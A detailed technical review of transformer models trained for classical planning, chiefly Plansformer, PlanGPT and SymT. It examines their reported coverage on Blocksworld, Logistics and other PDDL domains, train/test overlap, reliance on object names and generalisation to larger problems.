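As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no published results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable on competition problems like these. Smaller problems have become too easy to distinguish the best models. In a later revision of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly, solved about 97% of a set of PlanBench problems that included disguised versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. GPT-5.4 did much worse with direct prompting, but solved all the problems in three of the four domains when it was part of a system that wrote PDDL for a planner.

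*MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about spatial properties such as enclosure, order and knots, has the closest thing to a planning result for GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.8% of the planning puzzles, compared with 19.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's models are still improving at some kinds of planning, but GPT-6 Astra solved only 82% of the easy puzzles, while people solved nearly all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved as many PDDL problems as the best planners but very few of these puzzles, so its competition score may not indicate how well it handles other kinds of planning.

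## Plansformer: a code model trained on 14,400 plans per domain

Experiments with trained planners, unlike those with prompted LLMs, measure how many example plans a model needs. In *Plansformer*, Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022) further trained a code-writing model on 14,400 solved problems from one domain. The trained model solved 90% of new Blocksworld problems of the same size, while prompted GPT-3 at the time solved about 1% of a similar set.

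### The model and its examples

Pallagani and colleagues started from CodeT5, a model trained on code in eight programming languages. Its encoder reads the input text and its decoder writes the output. It is small, with about 220 million parameters according to *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Codex was a stronger code model, but its weights were not public.

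Plansformer is built on a code model, CodeT5, because a program, like a plan, is a sequence of steps in a strict format. In an early test, CodeT5 and T5, a related model for ordinary text, were trained on the same Blocksworld examples with the same settings. CodeT5 produced valid plans for 90% of the problems and T5 for 32%. A model's earlier training can therefore matter a great deal, and 14,400 examples might have achieved much less with a different starting model.

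For each of four domains, a program generated 18,000 small problems. Fast Downward, configured to guarantee the shortest plan, solved them all. Pallagani and colleagues trained on 80% of the problems (14,400), tested on the other 3,600, and averaged the results over five random splits.

They also condensed the two PDDL files into a single text, with markers for the goal, the initial state and the actions. This is one of their Blocksworld examples, with the facts of the initial state in a different order:

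| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Input: goal | on b1 b2, on b2 b3, ontable b3, on b4 b1, clear b4 |
| Input: initial state | ontable b1, ontable b3, on b2 b3, on b4 b2, clear b1, clear b4, handempty |
| Input: actions | pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack, each with its preconditions and effects |
| Output: plan, steps 1–3 | unstack b4 b2, put-down b4, pick-up b1 |
| Output: plan, steps 4–6 | stack b1 b2, pick-up b4, stack b4 b1 |

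Block b4 starts on b2, and b1 has to go between them. The plan moves b4 to the table, puts b1 on b2 and then puts b4 on b1.

The format leaves out PDDL's lists of predicates and objects, which Pallagani and colleagues describe as a saving in "knowledge-engineering efforts". This saves little work, since somebody still has to write every action's preconditions and effects. The format also limits the problem to 512 tokens and the plan to 150, which is enough for small problems but would rule out plans with many dozens of actions.

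### Valid plans in four domains

Each domain had its own model. In Towers of Hanoi, the planner moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Gripper, robots carry balls between rooms, and in Driverlog, drivers use trucks to deliver packages.

| Domain | Problem sizes | Average plan length | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–5 blocks | 9 | 90.04% | 88.44% |
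| Towers of Hanoi | 2–5 disks | 12 | 84.97% | 82.58% |
| Gripper | 2–5 balls, 3–5 robots, 2–4 rooms | 9 | 82.97% | 69.47% |
| Driverlog | 1–3 drivers, 1–3 trucks, 2–4 packages, 3–6 locations | 10 | 76.56% | 52.61% |

Both percentages are shares of all test problems. In Driverlog, nearly a third of the valid plans were longer than necessary, although every plan in the training data was as short as possible. The model can't have copied those longer plans, so it must have composed them itself.

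Without this training, the language models of the time almost never produced a valid plan. Averaged over the four domains, CodeT5 scored 0.6%, T5 0.25%, Codex 0.15% and GPT-2 zero. Part of what the training taught was to answer with a plan, so these scores don't show that the other models had no planning ability or that Plansformer learned all of its ability from the examples. In one printed answer, CodeT5 without the training mixed a few actions with scraps of the rules from its input, such as "not clear x".

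It is unclear what was wrong with Plansformer's invalid plans. Pallagani and colleagues divide them into "incomplete" plans, which are partly correct, and "failed" plans, which consist of impossible actions. Their main table classifies almost all of the invalid plans as incomplete, and they take this as evidence that the model understands which actions are permitted. But the supplement lists the same percentages with the labels swapped, and so does *Plansformer Tool*, a 2023 demonstration paper by Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues. If the swapped labels are right, almost all of the invalid plans consisted of impossible actions, which is evidence that the model lacks that understanding.

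Plansformer took an average of 0.06 seconds per problem, compared with 10.28 for Fast Downward, which Pallagani and colleagues round to a 200-fold speed-up. The comparison is between a model on a graphics processor, which doesn't guarantee a valid plan, and a search that proves its plan is the shortest. A classical planner that accepts any valid plan would usually be much faster than that search. Generating the training data also takes about 51 hours of search per domain (18,000 plans at 10.28 seconds each), so a user would need to solve about 18,000 further problems before Plansformer's speed made up for that time. The demonstration paper more modestly presents Plansformer as a fast complement to classical planners, which can take over when a correct answer matters.

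### Why text similarity misled

Pallagani and colleagues also scored the plans like translations, by their similarity to Fast Downward's plans. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and BLEU on the short phrases they have in common. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 0.93 | 0.89 | 83.64% |
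| Codex | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.15% |
| CodeT5 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| T5 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.25% |

Codex produced fewer valid plans than CodeT5 or T5, even though it appears to rank a distant but respectable second on similarity.

Suppose a model's plan for the example above leaves out only "put-down b4". The hand is then still holding b4 when it has to pick up b1, so the plan is invalid from its second action. But the plan still has 13 of the reference plan's 15 words in the right order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.93, the same as Plansformer's average.

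A correct plan can also get a low similarity score. If the reference plan moves b2 from b3 to the table and then b4 from b1 to the table, a plan that makes the two moves in the opposite order is just as good, but its ROUGE-L score is only 0.5. Pallagani and colleagues recognised the problem and used VAL to check validity, so the misleading scores don't affect their main results.

### How many Blocksworld problems there are

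Whether 14,400 examples is a lot depends on how many problems the domain contains. Helmert's (2025) University of Basel lecture slides, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, list the number of ways to arrange a given number of blocks when the hand is empty. A problem in Plansformer's Blocksworld data is a pair of different arrangements, one for the start and one for the goal, so N arrangements give N(N − 1) possible problems.

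| Blocks | Arrangements | Possible problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 13 | 156 |
| 4 | 73 | 5,256 |
| 5 | 501 | 250,500 |
| Total | | 255,918 |

If the training problems were all different, they covered 5.6% of the possible problems in this test. That is a large share for planning, where the number of possible problems usually far exceeds the size of any training set. Most of the 255,918 problems also differ only in which block has which name. For instance, swapping b1 and b4 throughout the example above and its plan gives another problem with a valid plan. If problems that differ only in this way are counted as one, there are 3 with two blocks, 26 with three, 223 with four and 2,104 with five, or 2,356 in all. The training set had about six examples for each on average.

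A typical five-block problem has 120 versions, one for every way of assigning the five names. If the training set was a random 5.6% of all problems, the chance that it contained none of the other 119 is

(1 − 0.056)^119 ≈ 0.001

So almost every test problem was probably the same as a training problem except for the names of the blocks. A program that looked up the matching problem and swapped the names in its plan would have solved nearly the whole test with the shortest possible plans. Plansformer's 90% is therefore weak evidence that it had learned a general method for Blocksworld.

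Hanoi has even fewer possible problems. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so n disks have 3ⁿ arrangements, and two to five disks give 66,060 pairs of different start and goal arrangements. The 14,400 examples are about 22% of these. This count allows any start and goal because the printed example in the paper has the disks spread over the pegs. Pallagani and colleagues describe the classic puzzle, in which all the disks move from the first peg to the last, but that would give only four problems with two to five disks.

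Plansformer was more sensitive to object names than it should have been. Names are arbitrary in planning, as Fritzsche and colleagues point out, so calling a block *a* instead of *b1* leaves the problem unchanged. When Pallagani and colleagues tested their Blocksworld model on the problems from the first PlanBench study, which use names like *a*, it produced valid plans for only 66%. They present this as a success because GPT-3 had managed 0.6% on those problems, and it does show that the model could handle names it had not seen in training. But the score is also 24 points lower than on other problems of about the same size. The names may not explain the whole drop, because many PlanBench goals mention only some of the blocks, whereas the goals in Plansformer's examples describe the whole arrangement.

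### Trained on three blocks, tested on five

In one small experiment, no test problem could be a renamed copy of a training problem. Pallagani and colleagues trained a model on all 162 problems with two or three blocks, then tested it on 50 problems with four blocks and 50 with five. The average plan had 4 actions in training and 10 in the test. The model produced valid plans for 64% of the test problems, compared with 87% for the main Blocksworld model, which was trained on 14,400 examples.

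Only the first of these results is extrapolation, since the main model was trained on thousands of problems with four and five blocks. It had 89 times as many examples, including ones of the right size, and did 23 points better. The model evidently learned far more per example from the first few examples than from the rest, and what it learned from them carried over to somewhat larger problems.

The 64% result is hard to reconcile with others in the supplement. Pallagani and colleagues also further trained each of their Hanoi, Gripper and Driverlog models on 500 Blocksworld problems of all sizes, and these models solved only 12% to 22% of the Blocksworld test set. Their earlier training may have interfered, or the model with 162 examples may have been trained on them for many more passes than usual. Under the standard settings, with three passes over the data in batches of eight, its weights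 would have been updated only about 60 times. The 64% comes from a single run with 100 test problems, so it needs repeating before anyone concludes that 162 examples are enough.

Going from three blocks to five is also a small step. Gupta and colleagues tested the released Blocksworld model on much larger problems, and it solved none of them.

### Learning a second domain

None of the four models solved any problem from another domain, even though the input includes the preconditions and effects of every action. Within one domain those rules are the same in every example, so a model could ignore them and still do well in training. Plansformer learned to solve problems in domains such as Blocksworld without learning to plan from a description of the rules.

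Pallagani and colleagues then trained the Blocksworld model on varying numbers of examples from a second domain. The table gives the share of valid plans in the new domain, except that the Hanoi column counts only shortest plans. The last row is for models trained only on that column's domain.

| Examples from the new domain | Hanoi (shortest plans) | Gripper | Driverlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.92% | 2.86% | 0% |
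| 1,000 | 13.18% | 9.42% | 1.92% |
| 1,500 | 32.58% | 20.53% | 17.57% |
| 2,000 | 44.50% | 26.56% | 37.81% |
| 5,000 | 57.27% | 64.22% | 82.72% |
| 10,000 | 86.64% | 77.22% | 78.56% |
| 14,400 | 95.22% | 87.17% | 93.75% |
| 14,400, no Blocksworld first | 82.58% | 82.97% | 76.56% |

The paper reports that 2,000 examples were enough for the model to produce half as many valid plans as the dedicated models. This is about right for Hanoi and Driverlog, but in Gripper it produced only a third as many. With fewer than 1,000 examples, it learned almost nothing useful in any of the three domains. The paper also reports that all three domains reached 90% with the full 14,400 examples, but Gripper reached only 87%.

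Later work suggests that larger models can improve with fewer examples. *Unlocking Large Language Model's Planning Capabilities with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on 100 samples significantly improved LLMs' planning.

With the full 14,400 Hanoi examples, the model that had started with Blocksworld produced valid plans for 97.05% of the Hanoi problems, which is the best result in the paper. The dedicated Hanoi model managed 84.97%. Pallagani and colleagues attribute the gain to similarities between the two domains, both of which involve stacking things. The other pairs of domains don't fit this explanation very well. Here is the share of valid plans in the second domain for every pair, with 14,400 examples from each:

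| First domain | Blocksworld second | Hanoi second | Gripper second | Driverlog second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.04% | 84.97% | 82.97% | 76.56% |
| Blocksworld | – | 97.05% | 87.17% | 93.75% |
| Hanoi | 95.44% | – | 65.50% | 90.06% |
| Gripper | 95.94% | 91.06% | – | 91.97% |
| Driverlog | 93.19% | 81.86% | 85.47% | – |

Ten of the twelve models trained on one domain and then another beat the model trained only on the second. Driverlog gained the most, by 13 to 17 points, whichever domain came first, although driving trucks has little in common with stacking blocks. The gains more likely came from learning what all four domains share, such as the input format and how a plan is written, than from similarities between the tasks. The models trained on two domains also had twice as much training in total, so it would have been useful to compare them with a dedicated model given twice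 as many passes over its own examples.

Differences of a few points mean little here. The model trained on Hanoi and then on Gripper scored 75.58% with 10,000 Gripper examples but 65.50% with 14,400. The model trained on Gripper and then on Blocksworld fell from 75.19% with 1,500 Blocksworld examples to 58.33% with 2,000. More data should not lower the score, so two training runs can evidently differ by 10 points or more without a clear cause.

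The model that scored 97.05% on Hanoi could no longer solve Blocksworld. Its Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 41% after fine-tuning on 500 Hanoi examples, and to zero after 10,000. Fine-tuning on the full set of Gripper or Driverlog examples also reduced it to zero. Fine-tuning changes the same weights the model used to solve Blocksworld, and nothing in the new examples rewards it for keeping that skill.

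Mixing the domains from the start prevents this. Pallagani and colleagues trained one model on all 57,600 examples, and it produced valid plans for 95.83% of problems in Blocksworld, 79.25% in Hanoi, 78.44% in Gripper and 63.03% in Driverlog. It beat the dedicated model in Blocksworld but trailed the dedicated models in the other three by 5 to 14 percentage points, even though it had as many training examples from each domain as they did.

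## PlanGPT and the cost of arbitrary object names

Plansformer started from a model that had already learned to write code. Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models*, instead trained a planner, PlanGPT, from scratch. It has the architecture of GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, but started with random weights, so it learned planning entirely from its training examples. They used 63,000 training problems per domain, more than four times as many as Plansformer, and PlanGPT solved nearly all of its test problems in several domains. Fritzsche and colleagues later found that one of the test sets overlapped heavily with the training set, and that in some domains PlanGPT depended on the objects' names.

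### From facts to tokens

PlanGPT is really eight models, one for each of eight domains. Each splits every fact into its predicate and its objects and treats each piece as one token. The three-block problem from the first section looks like this:

| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Initial state | on, C, A, ontable, A, ontable, B, clear, B, clear, C, handempty |
| Goal | on, A, B, on, B, C |
| Plan | unstack, C, A, put-down, C, pick-up, B, stack, B, C, pick-up, A, stack, A, B |

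Special markers separate the parts. The input leaves out the actions' preconditions and effects, so the model has to infer them from the example plans, and it can't be used on a domain it wasn't trained on.

PlanGPT's vocabulary contains a fixed number of names for each type of object. If a new problem uses other names, a program swaps them for names in the vocabulary. PlanGPT cannot solve a problem that has more objects of one type than the vocabulary has names for, which ruled out seven (4%) of the competition problems that Rossetti and colleagues tried.

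Rossetti and colleagues also corrected quirks in the programs that generate practice problems. The Logistics generator always put the first truck in the first city, the second truck in the second, and so on. A model could have learned to rely on this numbering, so they shuffled the names. In Zenotravel, where planes carry passengers and use fuel, the generator gave every plane an empty tank, so they varied the fuel levels.

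### 63,000 or 70,000 problems

Later papers give the size of PlanGPT's training set as either 63,000 or 70,000 problems. Rossetti and colleagues generated 70,000 problems per domain and trained on 63,000 of them, so 63,000 is the right number for comparisons with other trained planners. They also list 7,000 problems for testing and 1,000 for validation, for a total of 71,000. The validation problems were probably not among the 70,000, since the training and test problems already add up to that number.

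LPG, the planner that repaired GPT-4's plans in the PlanBench experiments, supplied up to four example plans for each problem, or as many as 252,000 per domain. The plans were not necessarily the shortest. Rossetti and colleagues wanted the model to learn that a problem can have several solutions.

The usual training loss penalises any departure from the example plan, even if the model's plan is valid. Rossetti and colleagues therefore ran VAL on the model's plans for the validation problems after every pass through the data, and stopped training when coverage had not improved for five passes. In three domains they examined closely, coverage kept rising after the loss on the validation problems started to worsen. In Satellite, this raised coverage on the test set from 68.0% to 75.3%.

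### Coverage with and without a validator

The simplest way to get a plan from PlanGPT is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Rossetti and colleagues also sampled ten plans per problem, and apparently counted the problem as solved if any was valid. In a follow-up, *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation*, Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2024) used beam search, which extends the ten most probable partial plans in parallel. They then added a validator that discards a partial plan as soon as it contains an action that is not permitted.

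The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with more than 6,000 problems per domain.

| Domain | Greedy (first paper) | Ten samples (first paper) | Greedy (follow-up) | Beam search | Beam search with validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Depots | 78.7 | 94.5 | 79.7 | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| Driverlog | 68.4 | 96.5 | 71.3 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| Floortile | 94.4 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
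| Logistics | 66.1 | 77.3 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 79.5 |
| Satellite | 75.3 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Visitall | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Zenotravel | 82.7 | 94.7 | 90.2 | 98.4 | 99.9 |

The greedy scores for Satellite and Zenotravel differ by 7 to 10 points between the papers, and the follow-up does not explain why. Differences of that size between the two halves of the table therefore mean little.

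Adding the validator to the beam search helped most in Logistics, where the model solved 1,049 more problems. Most of PlanGPT's invalid plans contained an action that was not permitted, such as loading a package into a truck that was somewhere else. The validator removed all of these, but some of the plans it kept legal still never reached the goal, and the number of such plans in Logistics rose from 1,126 to 1,360. This kind of validator checks only whether an action is allowed. The lack of information about which actions are useful also limited Claude Haiku 4.5 when it planned with a simulator.

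In Driverlog, ten independent samples scored 96.5%, compared with 87.8% for beam search with a validator. The plans in a beam often share their first actions, so a mistake there may make all ten fail. *Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-Based Planning Policies* (Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that passing PlanGPT's invalid plans to the planner LPG for repair did better than using either system alone.

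### The overlap in Visitall

In Visitall, a robot has to visit certain cells of a grid. Fritzsche and colleagues compared PlanGPT's training and test files for this domain and found that 1,931 of the 6,231 test problems (31%) were also in the training set.

The exact copies can't account for most of PlanGPT's score. When Fritzsche and colleagues reran the published model with greedy decoding, it solved 93.8% of the problems, or about 5,845. Even if it solved all 1,931 copies, it also solved about 3,914 of the other 4,300 problems, or 91%.

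But those other problems were not very new either. Of the 2,419 different initial states in the test set, 2,418 were also in the training set, so the model had already seen the grid and starting cell of almost every test problem. At most, the list of cells to visit was new. Because a route through every cell solves the problem for any list, a model that had memorised one such route for each initial state could have solved nearly the whole test set. Nobody has shown that PlanGPT did this, but its 94% is very weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar grid.

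PlanGPT solved 95% of the Visitall problems from past competitions, but this result is inconclusive because the problems may not have been new to the model. Rossetti and colleagues mention using competition problems when they built their Visitall data.

Fritzsche and colleagues cite "significant training/test set overlap" as a reason for not using any of PlanGPT's benchmarks, although they checked only Visitall. The overlap in the other seven domains is unknown. Chance duplicates should be much rarer in Blocksworld than in Visitall, because PlanGPT's Blocksworld problems have up to 20 blocks, which can be arranged in an enormous number of ways.

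### Names that give the answer away

Fritzsche and colleagues also renamed the objects in PlanGPT's problems and ran the published models again. They tried one random renaming of each kind.

| Domain | Objects renamed | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Blocks | 99.55% | 99.36% |
| Visitall | Locations | 93.80% | 0% |
| Floortile | Robots | 44.73% | 0.05% |
| Floortile | Tiles | 44.73% | 0% |

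The Visitall locations have names such as *loc-x1-y2*, which give their coordinates, and Rossetti and colleagues had not shuffled these names during training. PlanGPT had evidently learned to navigate by them. The input also states which locations are connected, and a classical planner uses only those facts. The same problem arises in Floortile, in which robots paint a grid of tiles, because the tiles' names give their positions and the robots' names are linked to the colours they carry.

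The test is harsh because PlanGPT had never seen a Visitall problem with arbitrary names. Its collapse therefore does not show whether it could have learned to use the connections if training had required it. The Blocksworld result is more encouraging. PlanGPT was trained on shuffled block names, and changing them hardly affected its performance.

Rossetti and colleagues reported 94.4% for the Floortile domain, but Fritzsche and colleagues got only 44.73% from the published model before they renamed anything. They suspect that Rossetti and colleagues released the wrong version of the model's weights.

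### PlanGPT against a classical planner

In *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (June 2026) compared PlanGPT with Fast Downward on competition problems from seven of the eight domains, leaving out Visitall. They generated one plan per problem. They ran Fast Downward with both a greedy search, which stops at the first plan it finds, and A*, a slower search that returns only shortest plans. The length score in the table is 1 for the shortest plan that any of the three systems found, lower for longer plans and 0 for unsolved problems.

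| Domain | PlanGPT solved | Greedy search solved | A* solved | PlanGPT length score | Greedy search length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Depots | 85% | 80% | 30% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Driverlog | 80% | 100% | 30% | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Floortile | 97% | 34% | 7% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Logistics | 43% | 100% | 71% | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Satellite | 60% | 100% | 41% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
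| Zenotravel | 90% | 100% | 61% | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Average | 79% | 88% | 46% | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Abdelkader and colleagues conclude that PlanGPT is "no better than a Greedy search strategy". That is fair on average, but the results differ greatly between domains. In Blocksworld, both systems solved every problem, and PlanGPT's plans were much shorter. In Logistics, PlanGPT solved fewer than half of the problems that greedy search solved.

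Testing only one plan per problem also understates PlanGPT's performance. Rossetti and colleagues had reported an average of 88% with ten samples per problem on competition problems from the same seven domains, after leaving out those with too many objects. Greedy search achieved the same average here. Rossetti and colleagues did not say exactly which problems they used, so the two sets may differ.

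PlanGPT's biggest win is in Floortile, a domain where it failed completely when the tiles had arbitrary names. Abdelkader and colleagues converted the problem files to the form that PlanGPT expects. If the tiles kept their coordinates, PlanGPT had information that Fast Downward ignores. The 97% they report is also surprisingly high compared with the 44.73% that Fritzsche and colleagues measured, though on different problems.

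Greedy search was also usually faster, and it needs no training or graphics processor and doesn't limit the number of objects. The time comparison excludes the time taken to train PlanGPT's eight models.

### How many texts describe one problem

Shuffling the object names, as PlanGPT does in Blocksworld, stops a model from relying on them, but it gives the model more to learn. Here are three versions of the three-block problem. The second replaces A with B, B with C and C with A, and the third only lists the facts in a different order.

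| Version | Initial state | Goal | First two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | on C A, ontable A, ontable B, clear B, clear C, handempty | on A B, on B C | unstack C A, put-down C |
| Renamed | on A B, ontable B, ontable C, clear C, clear A, handempty | on B C, on C A | unstack A B, put-down A |
| Reordered | clear C, handempty, ontable B, on C A, clear B, ontable A | on B C, on A B | unstack C A, put-down C |

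A person can see that these are the same problem, but an untrained network receives them as different strings of tokens, and the second requires a different answer.

The three names can go on the three blocks in 3! = 6 ways. The six facts of the initial state can come in 6! = 720 orders and the two goal facts in 2! = 2. One small problem therefore has 6 × 720 × 2 = 8,640 versions. With eight blocks and eight names, the names alone give 8! = 40,320 versions. In general, if a problem has |O| objects and the vocabulary has |V| names, there are

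|V|! / (|V| − |O|)!

ways to name the objects, and |I|! · |G|! ways to order the |I| facts of the initial state and the |G| facts of the goal. A larger vocabulary makes matters worse. If the three blocks can take any of 20 names, the total rises from 8,640 to almost 10 million.

Fritzsche and colleagues attribute PlanGPT's need for so much data to this combinatorial explosion. Their argument is sound, but the totals overstate how much PlanGPT has to learn. It sorts the facts before processing them, so it gets only one order for each choice of names. It also doesn't need examples of every choice. Twenty names can be assigned to twenty blocks in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, yet PlanGPT learned to handle renamed blocks from 63,000 problems. The count explains why a network needs many examples to learn that names don't matter, but not how many it needs.

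### Building the symmetry into the model

Fritzsche and colleagues designed a model, SymT (for "symmetry-aware transformer"), that doesn't have to learn all of this from examples. PlanGPT and SymT are both transformers, the type of network behind almost all LLMs. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates this list in several layers. In each layer, attention scores determine how much each of the other tokens contributes to a token's update.

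Attention by itself ignores order, so most transformers add a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text. PlanGPT learns a separate encoding for every position. Larger problems cause trouble because their text is longer and the encodings for the extra positions were never trained.

SymT has no position encodings, so its encoder treats the facts as an unordered set, and shuffling them can't affect the plan. This removes the factor of |I|! · |G|! with no training needed.

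Without position encodings, though, the model could not tell *on C A* from *on A C* if each word were a separate token. SymT therefore turns each fact into a single embedding (a list of numbers that the network takes as input). It joins the embeddings of the predicate and its objects in order, and a learned linear function converts the result to the right length. Goal facts get their own predicates, such as *goal_on*, so that the model can distinguish them from current facts. The decoder has no position encodings either, but it can infer the order of the actions because it reads the plan strictly from left to right.

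Names need a different treatment, because the model has to use them in its plan. During training, SymT receives two copies of each problem with different random names, along with correspondingly renamed plans. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_att + L_hid

L_pred is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong next token. L_att adds up the squared differences between the attention scores in the two copies. Suppose that in the original three-block problem the fact *on C A* gives *clear C* an attention score of 0.3, while in the renamed copy *on A B* gives *clear A* a score of 0.1. The two facts are the same in both copies except for the names, so this pair adds (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 to the penalty. L_hid does the same for the hidden states, but only for the first 32 of their 768 numbers. The other 736 can differ, presumably so the model can track which name belongs to which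 object.

SymT also uses the same weights in every layer, which reduces its size to 16 million parameters. Fritzsche and colleagues' version of PlanGPT has 117 million. They built a second, smaller SymT model that estimates how many actions remain until the goal instead of writing plans. To plan with it, a program tries every permitted action and takes the one that leads to the lowest estimate.

### What nine training problems contain

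Fritzsche and colleagues trained on 9 problems in Blocksworld, 4 in Gripper, 12 in Logistics and 207 in Visitall. These counts are not directly comparable with PlanGPT's 63,000, because each problem could supply many training examples. They chose problems small enough for a program to work out every reachable state, and used each state as a possible starting point, with a shortest plan from there to the goal.

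The nine Blocksworld problems have four, six or seven blocks. Including those in which the hand holds a block, there are 125 possible states with four blocks, 7,057 with six and 65,990 with seven. The goal is always to build one tower from all the blocks, so once every state is used as a starting point, two problems of the same size differ only in their block names. The nine problems therefore provide about 73,000 starting points that differ in more than names, more than PlanGPT's 63,000 problems, and they cover every possible problem of those three sizes. During training, the program could draw up to 7 million samples from them, each with two sets of block names. Gupta and colleagues, whose own models predict states instead of actions, call this "extensive data augmentation".

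SymT avoids the need to pose and solve thousands of separate large problems. Its training set is easy to produce because it contains only small problems, so SymT's usefulness depends on how well it extrapolates to larger ones.

### Larger problems

For comparison, Fritzsche and colleagues retrained PlanGPT on the same small problems, always with random names. Each model had up to 12 hours on one graphics processor, and they trained three copies of each. They produced plans in three ways:

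- Greedy: the model writes the whole plan without help.
- Filtered: a program blocks any token that would lead to an action that is not permitted.
- Restarted: the program also applies each action and gives the model the new state as a fresh problem.

The table shows the average percentage of problems solved. The first row for each domain tests interpolation and the second extrapolation.

| Test problems | PlanGPT greedy | PlanGPT filtered | PlanGPT restarted | SymT greedy | SymT filtered | SymT restarted | SymT estimates |
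|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 5 blocks (3 problems) | 56 | 56 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blocksworld, 9–17 blocks (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Gripper, 3–7 balls (3) | 0 | 44 | 0 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Gripper, 12–42 balls (16) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 79 | 2 |
| Visitall, 2–15 cells (37) | 5 | 67 | 41 | 87 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Visitall, 24–121 cells (219) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 64 | 42 |
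| Logistics, 2 or 4 goals (9) | 7 | 44 | 19 | 22 | 26 | 22 | 11 |
| Logistics, 7–15 goals (18) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SymT learned more than PlanGPT from the same data, except in Logistics. It solved most of the larger Gripper and Visitall problems when the program restarted it after every action, but almost none of the larger problems in any domain without help. The program helps substantially because it applies the transition function for the model and rules out every illegal move.

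Restarting had the opposite effect in Blocksworld. SymT solved every eight-block problem in the validation set when it wrote the whole plan itself, and none when the program restarted it. A restarted model has no record of its earlier actions, so it may have kept undoing them, but Fritzsche and colleagues do not analyse these failures. The best method solved only 13% of the problems with 9 to 17 blocks, although putting every block on the table and rebuilding the tower would have solved them all.

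The PlanGPT columns report results for a retrained version of the model, whose training problems had at most seven blocks. The published PlanGPT was trained on problems with up to 20 blocks and solved every competition problem in Blocksworld. The retrained version also used a vocabulary of 123 object names, enough for the largest test problem, so seven blocks could be named in about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ ways. The comparison is good evidence of how the two designs use a small training set, but a poor guide to how well PlanGPT can perform.

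The special treatment of names probably doesn't explain SymT's success at writing plans either. When Fritzsche and colleagues removed the two extra losses and kept the random names, SymT solved 15% of the larger Blocksworld problems with filtering (13% with the losses). With restarting, it solved 85% of the larger Gripper problems (79% with the losses) and 47% of the larger Visitall problems (64% with the losses). These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Adding the losses to PlanGPT didn't enable it to solve larger problems, apart from 4% in Visitall. Most of the gain must come from the other changes, such as dropping the position encodings and giving each fact one embedding, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

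The losses mattered more for the model that estimates distances. Without them, its score on the larger Visitall problems fell from 42% to 4%. The losses also made training much more stable. Across all of Fritzsche and colleagues' experiments, 19 training runs broke down without them and one with them.

### Why Logistics is hard, and what more data does

No version of either model solved any of the larger Logistics problems. Fritzsche and colleagues point to a known limit of graph neural networks, another kind of network used in planning research. These networks can't express some of the relations that Logistics requires, such as the link between a package, its truck and the city they are in. But that limit doesn't obviously apply to transformers, and 12 training problems with at most five goals may have been too few.

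*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) offers another reason to expect differences between domains. It tested transformers that check plans instead of writing them. In a domain called Colors, a model trained on plans of up to 100 actions could check longer plans with more objects when no action deleted any facts. In the ordinary version, where actions delete facts, its accuracy declined as the plans got longer or the number of objects grew. Writing a plan is a different task, but it also requires keeping track of facts that stop being true.

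In *Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation* (2026), Gieselmann, von Huelsen and colleagues at Amazon took the more direct approach of using more data. They trained a PlanGPT-type model on 100,000 Logistics problems with up to 50 cities and 50 packages. With ten candidate plans per problem, it solved 99.3% of new problems from the same range. For Blocksworld, they used 999,270 training problems with 3 to 100 blocks, each with a shortest plan from a special-purpose solver. The model solved 97.5% of new problems with 26 to 100 blocks, while Fast Downward, looking for shortest plans, solved none of them in 20 minutes.

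So a transformer with no special treatment of symmetry can solve Logistics problems, as well as Blocksworld problems far larger than SymT's, when it is trained on problems just as large. Gieselmann and colleagues did not test problems beyond the training range, and in Logistics they tested only problems that LAMA had solved within 20 minutes.

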